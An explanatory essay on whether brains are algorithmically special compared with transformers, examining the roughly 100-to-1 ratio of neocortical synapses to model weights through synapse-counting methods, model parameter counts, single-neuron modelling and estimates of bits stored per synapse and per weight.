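# Are brains algorithmically special compared with transformers, and what does a 100-to-1 ratio of synapses to weights show?

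## What is being compared, and what would make a brain algorithmically special?

A human brain and a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, both consist of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. In the brain, the units are nerve cells, or neurons, and the connections are synapses, junctions through which one neuron influences another and whose strength can change with learning. In the model, the connections have weights, also called parameters, which are numbers set by training. On common estimates, the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that is central to perception, language and reasoning, has about a hundred times as many synapses as a large language model has weights. Some people take this synapse-to-weight ratio to show how much more powerful the brain is, while others conclude that artificial networks learn better than brains, since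 they store so much knowledge in so few connections.

Much of the disagreement appears in a short online exchange from 2025 about whether the fast switching of computer chips means that AIs will think faster than people. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, said that an "extremely crude" comparison of weights with neocortex synapses gives "something like a 100x difference". He guessed that the brain is also "doing significantly fancier things" than a transformer, the network design behind current language models. Another participant partly agreed, saying that brains have better long-term memory and keep learning all the time, whereas a language model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date. But this participant thought that human brains "aren't too special algorithmically".

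Whether these two people disagree depends on what they mean by "algorithm", which is hard to say without some idea of how each kind of network works.

### Neurons and synapses

A resting neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When another neuron sends it a signal, the synapse between them releases a chemical that moves this voltage up or down, and a strong synapse moves it further than a weak one. The neuron adds up the changes that arrive close together in time. If the total crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down its output fibre (the axon) to the synapses it forms on other cells. Spikes are much alike, so a neuron signals intensity largely by how often it fires.

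An artificial neuron keeps the adding-up and drops most of the rest. It takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, and computes

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where b is a further adjustable number and f is a simple function, for instance one that replaces every negative total with zero. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and −3, and b is zero. The total is 1 − 3 = −2, and the unit stays silent. If training moves the second weight to −0.5, the total becomes 0.5 and the unit responds to the same inputs. There are no spikes here. The output number plays roughly the part of a firing rate.

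Artificial neurons have always resembled biological ones only loosely. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes the perceptron, an early machine that read holes punched in a card and predicted whether the next would be on the left or the right, and calls its units neurons "only in spirit". In the same article, the neurobiologist Mac Shine points out that biological neurons are living cells with their own DNA and internal machinery. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and thousands of axons can converge on a single one, so it has far more synapses than neurons.

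### How a transformer predicts text

A transformer reads and writes text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. It first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers that alternate between two kinds.

An attention layer moves information between tokens. In "The violin cracked, so Anna had it repaired", the vector for "it" is of little use until it has picked up something from "violin". To arrange this, the layer multiplies every token's vector by three tables of weights and so obtains three new vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token i with the key of each token j up to and including i itself, and turns the matches into shares that add up to one:

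share of token j = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

The number of entries in each query and key vector is d, and the sum runs over all the tokens that token i can draw on. Token i then receives the values of those tokens, mixed in these proportions. If "violin" gets a share of 0.8, most of the mixture that "it" receives comes from "violin".

A feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately, passing it through a large bank of the artificial neurons described above and adding the result back to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again for the next one.

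The weights are the numbers in the tables, which stay the same for every text. The model computes the attention shares afresh for each passage and then discards them, so they are not weights. A count of a transformer's parameters therefore leaves out these temporary connections between tokens.

### How training sets the weights

Before training, the network's weights are random and its predictions are no better than chance. Training consists of showing the network a stretch of text, comparing its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusting the weights a little. The usual measure of error, the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.7.

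The hard part is to find out which of many billions of weights deserve the blame. One could alter a single weight, run the network again and keep the change if the loss fell, but that takes at least one run per weight. Backpropagation, which Geoffrey Hinton helped to popularise in 1986, gets all the answers together. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus, and it delivers for every weight w the slope ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss L changes as that weight changes. Each weight then takes a small step downhill:

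w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with η setting the size of the step. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this produces a model that can continue almost any text. Developers then adjust the weights further, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

After training, a transformer's weights normally stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that it did a good job. The praise doesn't change the weights. Brains have no such division between training and use.

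### Four meanings of "algorithm"

An algorithm is a procedure, distinct from the material that carries it out. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), compares this to software that programmers can compile for different processors. Neurons and silicon chips might run the same high-level algorithm, though one might suit it far better. The brain's low power consumption, about 20 watts, is weak evidence of a special algorithm, since much of that efficiency may come from the material.

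Even setting aside what brains and computers are made of, "algorithm" has several meanings. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Adam Marblestone, who works on neuroscience and AI, distinguished a network's architecture, learning algorithm, starting weights and cost functions, which define what the network learns to minimise. For the comparison with brains, it helps to count the starting weights as part of the architecture, since both are in place before any experience, and to add the procedures that a network has learned.

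The learning rule is the procedure that decides how each synapse or weight changes with experience. For transformers it is backpropagation followed by the small downhill step. Nobody knows the brain's equivalent in full. People who call the brain's algorithm special often mean its learning rule, though they don't always distinguish it from other things. For example, Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, discusses the learning rule under the heading of "architecture magic" and calls it the most obvious place to look for such magic.

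Architecture, in the narrow sense, is which units feed which others and in what order. A transformer passes a signal once through a fixed stack of layers for each token, whereas signals in the cortex can circulate because many connections run backwards or sideways.

Learners can also differ in their training signal, which determines what counts as an error or a success. A language model spends most of its training on predicting the next token. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the brain as a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which handles innate reflexes and provides rewards. The article argues that survival and reproduction come too late to serve as rewards themselves, since an animal can't learn from its own death. Evolution instead supplied intermediate rewards for food and warmth, and also for play and exploration, which bring no immediate benefit but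 build skills for later. Two learners with the same wiring and learning rule could turn out very differently if their training signals differed this much.

Finally, "algorithm" can refer to the computations that result from learning, such as the steps a trained network uses to add two numbers. The same wiring and learning rule can produce different algorithms in this sense. Gwern describes experiments in which a small network trained on an arithmetic problem first memorises the examples and fails on new ones. With much more training under the same rule, it sometimes switches to a general method that works on both, a change researchers call grokking.

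A brain could be special in one of these respects and ordinary in the others. One view is that the cortex does much the same thing as a transformer, building a large predictive model of the world, and that the human advantage comes from structures beneath the cortex that have no counterpart in a language model. On this view, the brain's training signal is special but the cortex is fairly ordinary. A rival view attributes the advantage to the cortex's own learning procedure. Evidence that trained brains and trained transformers represent sentences alike would do little to show which view is right, because different learning rules can produce similar representations.

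An algorithm can be special without being complicated. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes allows for some fine-tuned complexity in the brain's design, but not necessarily more than a small team of programmers could work out by trial and error. He is also quite confident that AI needs important new ideas before it can do science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. Both views can be true if the missing algorithm is short and nobody has found it.

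These distinctions make the 2025 exchange look less like a contradiction. The commenter granted that brains learn continually, which concerns the learning rule and when it operates. The commenter could still be right that brains aren't special in their wiring, or in what they compute once they have learned. Harms's "fancier things" could refer to any of these four.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

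People also differ in how much they claim. Suppose a learner has N adjustable connections, learns from an amount of experience D, and uses an amount of computation C. The weak claim is that a brain reaches a given level of ability with a smaller N, D or C than a transformer needs. The strong claim is that there is some human ability a transformer can't achieve, however large N, D and C become.

If only the weak claim is true, developers can make up for an inferior algorithm with more chips and more text, as long as both are available, but if the strong claim is true, no amount of either will be enough.

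The weak claim combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The brain has a hundred times more connections, so by raw count it does not use them sparingly. Its supposed advantage is in data, and Harms called humans "wildly more data efficient". When the other commenter asked for a source, he replied that he had no good one. He was thinking of how many passes over a statement a model needs in training before it absorbs it, and how poorly language models learn an unfamiliar board game from a description in the prompt. He thought neither observation was very solid, and said he would not be much surprised if large transformers with a comparable store of earlier learning proved just as efficient. Gwern also points out that larger networks generally learn more from each example than smaller ones do, so a learner with a hundred times more connections might need less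 data for that reason alone, even without a better algorithm.

Two opposing arguments about computation depend on what evolution could do. One is that evolution had a very long time to fill the brain with finely tuned machinery, almost as if the learner had trained over millions of lifetimes. The other is that engineers should be able to do much better than evolution, which can't plan ahead and was barely selecting for skills such as programming. Byrnes mostly rejects the first argument and has limited sympathy for the second. He estimates that the brain's computation on irrelevant tasks such as smell accounts for perhaps a factor of two, and he regards the difference between neurons and chips as the larger unknown.

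The strong claim is much harder to establish. A model's failure at a task shows only that it fails at its present size and with its present training. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a large enough feed-forward network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, so suitable weights exist for a vast range of tasks. The strong claim must therefore be that training will not find those weights, or that the task requires something outside the design. An ability that did not improve at all as models grew would be evidence for the claim.

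Whether continual learning supports the strong claim depends on whether "transformer" means the network alone or the network together with the usual way of training and running it. Adding parameters to a model with frozen weights does not make the weights change during use, so in that sense no increase in size brings continual learning. But developers choose to freeze the weights, and they could keep training the model. Doing so without damaging what the model has already learned is an unsolved engineering problem, or at least a hard one.

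### Four readings of the factor of 100

Writers have read the ratio in four main ways. Harms takes it as a crude measure of how much more powerful the brain is, and guesses that better algorithms add to the brain's lead. Hinton draws nearly the opposite conclusion, suggesting that a chatbot may have a "much better learning algorithm" because it knows far more than any person with around a hundredth of the connections (reported in Fortune, 2023). Byrnes argued in 2023 that the count overstates what the brain holds, because its 100 trillion synapses store at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. Branwen speculates that brains have far more connections than their small supply of data would seem to call for, and that this is why people generalise well and memorise badly.

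Harms, Hinton and Byrnes each rely on something besides the ratio. Harms judges that brains are more capable, and Hinton that chatbots know more. Both can be true, because knowing many facts and coping with an unfamiliar problem are different abilities. Byrnes questions whether the two counts are comparable. If a synapse stores much less than a weight, dividing one count by the other compares unlike things, and neither Harms nor Hinton can take the factor of 100 at face value.

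## Where does the factor of 100 come from?

The factor of 100 usually comes from dividing 100 trillion synapses by a trillion weights, both round numbers. The blog post *efficiency* uses this calculation to put the human brain at about 100 times the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and then compares their energy use. Training GPT-4 took perhaps 2,000 times as much energy as a person uses in 25 years, for a network with a hundredth of the connections, which supposedly makes it about 200,000 times less efficient. Any error in the factor of 100 causes a proportional error in that figure.

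Both round numbers are shaky. Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain, and OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4.

### How anatomists count synapses

Anatomists estimate the number of synapses in the neocortex by counting them in tiny samples of tissue, calculating their density, and multiplying it by the volume of the neocortex. In *Stereology of Neuronal Connections* (2003), Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues did this for five young men who had died with no record of brain disease. To find the volume, they sliced each brain, laid a grid of points over the slices and counted the points that landed on cortex. To find the density, they took small blocks at random from each region, stained the synapses, and photographed sections less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick under an electron microscope.

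A large synapse extends through more sections than a small one, so counting every synapse visible in a single section would bias the count towards large ones. The group therefore compared pairs of neighbouring sections and counted a synapse only if it appeared in one and not in the other. This gives large and small synapses the same chance of being counted, because each has only one edge in a given direction. The tissue also shrank by 22% during preparation, which packed the synapses closer together and would have made the total more than a quarter too high without a correction.

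The average neocortex had a volume of 590 cubic centimetres and a density of 0.28 synapses per cubic micrometre. There are 10¹² cubic micrometres in a cubic centimetre, so

N = 0.28 × 590 × 10¹² ≈ 1.65 × 10¹⁴

or 165 trillion synapses. The individual brains ranged from 130 to 193 trillion. Some of that spread is sampling error, since the group counted an average of only 288 synapses per brain, and each one stood for more than half a trillion others. They put the typical error for a single brain at 14%. Individual regions were less certain still: at the back of the brain, the density was 0.16 in one man and 0.61 in another.

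Other sources give similar figures, but mostly because they draw on the same work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), an earlier paper from the group, reports 164 trillion in five young male brains, apparently the same five as in the 2003 count. Bente Pakkenberg, who worked on that count, and her co-authors gave a rounded 150 trillion in *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003). That paper is the primary source for the entry *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* in the reference database BioNumbers.

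Estimates for the whole brain involve more guesswork. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* starts from 140 trillion synapses in the neocortex, a figure that also traces back to Pakkenberg's paper. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only about 44% of its energy, so AI Impacts guesses that the whole brain has between 1.3 and 2.3 times as many synapses, or 180 to 320 trillion. The 80% looks too high for this purpose. It implies a neocortex of about 1,000 cubic centimetres, far more than Tang and colleagues measured, so it probably includes the white matter underneath, which is mainly long-distance fibres and has few synapses.

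### What newer microscopes find

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) reports a count of synapses throughout a block of brain tissue a little over a cubic millimetre in size. Surgeons had removed the tissue from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team cut the block into 5,019 sections, photographed them all, and trained software to find the synapses. It found about 150 million. Hand checks showed that it missed 11% of the synapses that excite the receiving cell and 35% of those that inhibit it, and made some false detections. Correcting for these errors raised the total to about 153 million.

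If the entire neocortex had this density, it would contain about 86 trillion synapses, roughly half of Tang's figure. But the block came from one place in one patient, and it included some white matter.

Another technique gives higher numbers. An ion beam shaves a sample a few nanometres at a time while a microscope photographs each new surface, and researchers then reconstruct every synapse in three dimensions. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* collects densities from several areas of human neocortex. They range from 0.44 to 0.76 synapses per cubic micrometre, and most are below 0.5. These densities apply to the tissue between cell bodies and blood vessels, roughly nine-tenths of the cortex. At a density of 0.47, the neocortex would have about 250 trillion synapses.

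The two techniques give different synapse densities even for essentially the same part of the brain. Shapson-Coe's block came from the middle temporal gyrus, a ridge on the side of the brain, and had about 0.15 synapses per cubic micrometre. The ion-beam method gave 0.49 for one layer of essentially the same region. White matter, cell bodies and differences between layers would explain some of this more than threefold gap, but probably not all of it.

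Some published densities differ by far more. *Ultrastructural sublaminar-specific diversity of excitatory synaptic boutons in layer 1* lists about 530 million synapses per cubic millimetre in the top layer of the human temporal cortex and only 2.4 million in the fourth. The paper suggests that counting methods, sex and age may contribute to the gap. The low figure is hard to believe as a density for all synapses, because with the 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre that Shapson-Coe and colleagues found, each neuron would have about 150 synapses, when other counts give thousands.

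Researchers who need a single density sometimes choose a high one. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a simulation with an assumed density of 0.66 synapses per cubic micrometre throughout the cortex. At that density, a neocortex of Tang's average size would have about 390 trillion synapses. Density also varies with age. According to *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*, it peaks between the ages of one and two at about 50% above the adult average, then declines until about 16.

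For an adult neocortex, 150 trillion is a reasonable central figure, but the true number could easily be half or twice that.

### How many weights does a model have?

A model's developer knows exactly how many weights it has, and the number is public for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mistral Large 4, a 2026 model from the French company Mistral AI, has 1.05 trillion weights.

It uses only 49 billion of them, less than 5%, to process each token. Large models often split their feed-forward layers into many blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of these for each token. The total parameters are all the weights the model stores, and the active parameters are those it uses for one token. Two earlier open-weight models have a similar design. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, and Kimi K2, from 2025, has about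 a trillion total and 32 billion active. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, does not split its layers this way and uses all its 175 billion weights for every token.

The trend depends heavily on whether we count total or active parameters. With 150 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the ratio of synapses to weights was about 860 for GPT-3. For Mistral Large 4, it has fallen to about 140 by total parameters but risen to about 3,100 by active parameters, because the newer model uses fewer weights per token than GPT-3.

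OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, and the figures that circulate are rumours. According to a common one, GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights, which would make the ratio about 83. If one of today's closed models had 10 trillion, its ratio would be 15. The factor of 100 therefore applies to models with one or two trillion weights, and we can't tell from public information whether it holds for the most capable ones.

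### Counting only the language areas

Much of the neocortex handles things a text model never does, such as seeing and moving. In 2022, Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, tried to count only the synapses that deal with language. He used Broca's and Wernicke's areas, two regions long associated with producing and understanding speech, which together cover three of the roughly 50 areas on a standard map of the cortex, or about 6%. He assumed they had 400 to 700 million neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which gives 400 to 700 billion synapses. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of the time, had 540 billion weights. Millidge concluded that brains and language models needed about the same number of connections for similar performance. Dividing his estimate by the total parameters of Mistral Large 4 gives a ratio of 0.4 to 0.7, so the model would have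 more connections than the brain's language areas.

The result depends on the figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron. Millidge chose the bottom of a range of 1,000 to 10,000, partly because some types of neuron have fewer synapses and partly because the number was easy to work with. He assumed 16 billion neurons for the whole cortex, which gives 16 trillion synapses, about a tenth of what Tang and colleagues found.

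Direct measurements are much higher. Tang and colleagues calculated 6,940 synapses per neuron, and the block that Shapson-Coe and colleagues studied had about 9,500 per neuron. The two figures may differ partly because of the neuron count. Tang's figure implies about 24 billion neurons in the neocortex, but the review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion. Dividing Tang's total number of synapses by 16 billion neurons gives about 10,300 per neuron.

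At 7,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, Millidge's language areas have 2.8 to 7 trillion synapses. That is about 3 to 7 times the total parameters of Mistral Large 4, and 5 to 13 times those of PaLM. Taking 6% of 150 trillion synapses, which avoids counting neurons, gives 9 trillion, or nearly 9 times Mistral Large 4's total. The match he found in 2022 came from the low synapse count. Even with that count, the match didn't extend to hearing, where he estimated 700 billion to a trillion synapses, while OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper came close to human accuracy at transcription with little more than a billion weights.

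### How the choice of counts changes the ratio

The table divides each synapse count by three parameter counts, treating one synapse as equal to one weight.

| Part of the brain | Synapses (trillions) | Ratio to GPT-3 (175 billion) | Ratio to Mistral Large 4, total (1.05 trillion) | Ratio to Mistral Large 4, active (49 billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neocortex, scaled up from Shapson-Coe and colleagues | 86 | 490 | 82 | 1,800 |
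| Neocortex, common figure | 150 | 860 | 140 | 3,100 |
| Neocortex, from ion-beam densities | 250 | 1,400 | 240 | 5,100 |
| Whole brain, AI Impacts | 180–320 | 1,000–1,800 | 170–300 | 3,700–6,500 |
| Language areas, Millidge | 0.4–0.7 | 2.3–4 | 0.4–0.7 | 8–14 |
| Language areas, corrected | 2.8–7 | 16–40 | 2.7–6.7 | 57–140 |

A comparison of how much each network can store should count all of a model's weights, including those it doesn't use for a given token, because it still stores them. On the brain's side, it is sensible to count the synapses in the neocortex, which holds much of what people know about the world. For a model with a trillion weights, this gives a ratio between roughly 80 and 240, so "about 100" is fair as an order of magnitude. Leaving out the roughly 30% of the cortex that deals with vision would lower the central figure from 140 to 100, which is well within the uncertainty.

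The whole-brain ratio suits a comparison with a machine that has to do everything a brain does, including controlling a body. It is less useful for a comparison with a chatbot, and it depends on a guess about how many synapses lie outside the neocortex.

The ratio for the language areas is best treated as a lower bound. Language models explain chemical reactions and write computer programs, and people use far more of the cortex than Broca's and Wernicke's areas for these tasks. A ratio of 3 to 9 might be fair for grammar and vocabulary, but it leaves out most of the knowledge and reasoning that people also ask these models for.

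Active parameters are useful for estimating computation, because a transformer does about one multiplication and one addition per active weight for each token. But the ratio of 3,100 compares the weights a model uses in one step with every synapse in the neocortex. Most cortical neurons are silent at any moment, so a fair comparison would count only the synapses that carry signals during a similar step. To do that, we would first need to decide how much brain time corresponds to one token.

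## Is one synapse worth one weight?

The ratios so far treat one synapse as equal to one weight. A synapse could be worth more or less than that, partly because a connection takes part in a computation whenever a signal passes through it, and its strength also stores something the network has learned. A synapse might be worth many weights for computation but less than one for storage.

### How much a single neuron computes

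The artificial neuron described earlier adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function. A cortical neuron receives its inputs through synapses on branching fibres called dendrites, and neighbouring synapses on a branch can amplify one another's signals before they reach the cell body. To find out how much complexity this adds, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate a cortical neuron.

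Their neuron was a detailed computer simulation of a large cell from the fifth layer of rat cortex, built from thousands of differential equations. The group fed it random patterns of synaptic input and recorded its voltage and spikes. They then trained networks to predict both from the same input, millisecond by millisecond.

The group first tested a much simpler textbook neuron that only sums its inputs, lets the sum fade and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit matched it almost perfectly. The rat cell was far harder to match. Ordinary networks failed in every configuration the group tried, and a good fit required a network that uses a stretch of earlier input and has seven layers with 128 channels each. That network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the published version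 of the paper, gives a range of five to eight layers. A summary in *In the Spotlight*, from the group's own institute, ELSC, equates one neuron to 600 to 900 artificial ones.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules that let current into the cell at many synapses. They pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. With these receptors removed from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

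Human neurons seem to be even harder to predict. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares simulated human and rat cells from the upper layers of the cortex. Networks of every depth tested predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell, which the paper attributes to the human cell's larger, more elaborate dendrites and to NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. In one comparison reviewed in *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, the dendrites of a human neuron from these layers totalled 11.6 millimetres in length, about twice the rodent figure.

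The network that imitated the rat cell had about 10 million parameters, and a cortical neuron has only thousands of synapses. This doesn't show that a synapse is worth hundreds of weights, because much of the 10 million came from the choice of network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes an artificial unit whose slowly fading internal memories suit the task better. It predicted the same simulated cell's spikes about as well with 50,000 parameters, and a version that groups its inputs into branches needed only 8,104. That is roughly one parameter per synapse, if we assume the 7,000 to 10,000 synapses that anatomists find on a human cortical neuron.

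Even the smaller number doesn't measure what a neuron has learned. Many of the parameters describe how dendrites and receptors behave, which is much the same in every cell of the type, so one description could serve billions of neurons, each with its own synaptic strengths. The imitation experiments are therefore good evidence that a biological neuron can compute more than an artificial one, but weak evidence that a synapse stores more than a weight. They also measure what a neuron can do when given random input, and ELSC leaves open how much of this ability the brain uses.

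### Information in the wiring

A better argument for extra storage is that a synapse carries information through which neurons it connects. Most pairs of neurons in the cortex have no direct connection, and learning can affect which pairs do, whereas training a standard transformer doesn't change its pattern of connections.

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so picking one item out of n takes log₂ n bits. Suppose the cortex has 20 billion neurons and a synapse could lead to any of them. Identifying its target then takes log₂(20 billion) ≈ 34 bits. Allow 16 more for its strength, since computers commonly store each weight of a language model in 16 bits. That makes

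34 + 16 = 50 bits

per synapse, against 16 per weight. Each synapse would be worth about three weights, and the ratio of 860 for GPT-3 would rise to about 2,700.

The 34-bit figure is far too high. It counts the same synapses listed in a different order as different wiring, and correcting for that alone leaves about 23 bits. More importantly, a neuron can't form a synapse with just any other neuron. Unless the main branches grow, a synapse can form only where an axon passes close enough to a dendrite for a spine, a tiny bump on the dendrite, to bridge the gap.

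Stepanyants, Hof and Chklovskii (2002) estimated that 26% of these possible sites have a synapse in mouse neocortex, and 12 to 23% in macaque visual cortex. Suppose a stretch of dendrite has 40 possible sites and 10 synapses. There are about 850 million ways to choose the 10 sites, so specifying the choice takes about 30 bits, or 3 per synapse. If fewer of the sites are in use, each synapse carries more information. Stepanyants and colleagues put the maximum at 3 to 5 bits per synapse.

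The brain can use this capacity only if learning decides where synapses go. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues simulated one way this could work in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014). Synapses that no memory uses disappear, new ones sprout at random, and those that land where a memory can use them survive. In a small example, learning strengthened 28 of a network's 49 synapses. Removing the other 21 did not change what the network could recall, so the network stored more per synapse.

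Genes and chance also shape real wiring, so the 3 to 5 bits are best treated as an upper limit on the information that could come from experience.

### How precisely a synapse holds its strength

The figure of 16 bits for a synapse's strength was borrowed from computers, but a biological measurement can replace it. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used pairs of synapses that one axon occasionally makes on the same dendrite in the rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. Both synapses have received the same incoming spikes and sit on the same stretch of the receiving cell, so if experience sets strength precisely, they should end up equally strong.

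The group used the volume of the spine's head as a stand-in for strength, because the two correlate closely. In 17 such pairs from three rats, the two volumes typically varied by only about 8% around their average, while volumes in general spanned a 60-fold range. With that much scatter, two sizes have to differ by about 17% before an ideal observer can tell them apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. The number of distinguishable sizes is then

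N = log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

and log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. Bartol and colleagues call 26 a minimum, since errors in measuring the spines would make the pairs look less alike than they are.

A later analysis of the main tissue block gave a similar answer. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted the spines into bins that did not overlap and found 24 sizes, with an uncertainty of about 5. That allows 4.6 bits if all sizes are equally common, or 4.1 bits at the frequencies observed. This analysis relied on only 10 pairs. The result doesn't hold throughout the hippocampus. In the neighbouring dentate gyrus, they found just five sizes, or about 2 bits, and human neocortex could resemble either region.

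A strength can be precise and still be hard to read. A weak synapse may release its chemical for only one spike in ten, and chance decides which. If p is the probability of release, averaging out this noise to a relative error CV takes

n = (1 − p) / (p · CV²)

spikes. With p = 0.1 and the 8.3% that Bartol and colleagues measured, that is about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. At p = 0.5 it is still more than two minutes. A weight, by contrast, has the same value every time the computer reads it. Stored strengths also drift. The receptors on a spine fluctuate in number, and *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* describes how this can erase information unless the cell spends energy to prevent it.

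Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that synapses with only a few possible strengths store about as much as continuously adjustable ones, even though their coarseness makes new memories overwrite old ones. This holds as long as each neuron has fewer than a critical number of these synapses, and that number is comparable to the number per neuron in real brains.

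Redundancy is a stronger reason to count a synapse as less than one weight. The pairs in the hippocampus are a direct example, since two synapses that always end up with the same strength hold hardly more information than one, however precise they are. Some large cortical cells make four to eight synapses on the same partner, and neighbouring neurons often respond to much the same things.

Many synapses may also change slowly or hardly at all with experience, so their strengths would store little information about it. It is unclear how common this is, and some of a transformer's weights may store just as little about its training data.

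Most cortical neurons are silent at any moment, so most synapses add nothing to the current step of computation, but they can still store information for later. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of their weights at a time. These models stored only about 1.3 times less per weight than models that used every weight for every token, so a connection that is usually idle can evidently store almost as much as one in constant use.

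### Using the same weight many times

A transformer reuses each active weight for every token. In the sentence about Anna's violin, the model computes the query for "violin" by multiplying that token's vector by a table of weights. For "cracked", it multiplies a different vector by the same table. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, it uses every number in the table 1,000 times. If each position had its own table, the model would need 1,000 times as many of these weights, and whatever it learned about violins at the start of a passage wouldn't help at the end.

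A convolutional network, an artificial neural network designed for images, applies one small set of weights at every position. The visual cortex can't share synapses across space this way. A neuron that detects vertical edges in the centre of the visual field has synapses from fibres that carry signals from the centre. An edge further to the left excites other fibres, so detecting it takes another neuron with its own synapses. If a detector needs 25 connections and the visual field has 10,000 patches, the cortex needs 250,000 synapses for this one kind of edge, while a convolutional network needs 25 weights.

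The saving is smaller for language than this example suggests, because brains reuse synapses over time. The synapses that process one spoken word also process the next, as a transformer's weights process one token after another. Eye movements give vision some of the same benefit by bringing different objects to the same patch of cortex. Separate copies most clearly require extra synapses in the senses that map space, but leaving out vision altogether would lower the overall ratio by only about 30%.

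Whether reuse matters depends on whether we are comparing computation or storage. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion weights per token, so over a passage of about 3,100 tokens it uses weights 150 trillion times, which equals the number of synapses in the neocortex. If we count each use as a connection, there is no gap between the two. For storage, a weight used 3,100 times is still one number. Copying does reduce the brain's total for storage, since 10,000 nearly identical edge detectors hold little more learned information than one.

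### How many bits a weight stores

A weight that occupies 16 bits of computer memory holds fewer than 16 bits of learned information. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a weight holds by training small language models on invented biographies. Each fictional person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, nearly all chosen at random. Random choices make the information easy to calculate. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each contains log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits of information, and a university chosen from 300 contains about 8.

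Allen-Zhu and Li used the accuracy of the models' predictions to calculate the minimum amount of information the models must have stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the limit was about 2 bits per weight across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. It was about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. After further training, a model could use the stored facts to answer questions, such as one about someone's birthday. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of the useful passages reduced that loss to a factor of two.

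In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Encoding a token using the model's predictions takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. The amount memorised is the total number of bits this saves compared with encoding the tokens without the model, which takes a known number of bits per token. The group enlarged the dataset until the total saving stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight in models with up to about 7 million weights. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

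*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises these results as 2 to 4 bits per weight, but other tests can give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for small transformers that had to memorise random labels.

The 4.7 bits for a synapse and the 2 and 3.6 bits for a weight measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that a synapse stores a little more than a weight. The 4.7 bits count the strengths a synapse can have, whether or not the brain can use the differences between them. The 2 and 3.6 bits are the amount of information a whole network reproduced, divided by its number of weights. A fair comparison would set the 4.7 bits against the number of values a weight needs to be able to take.

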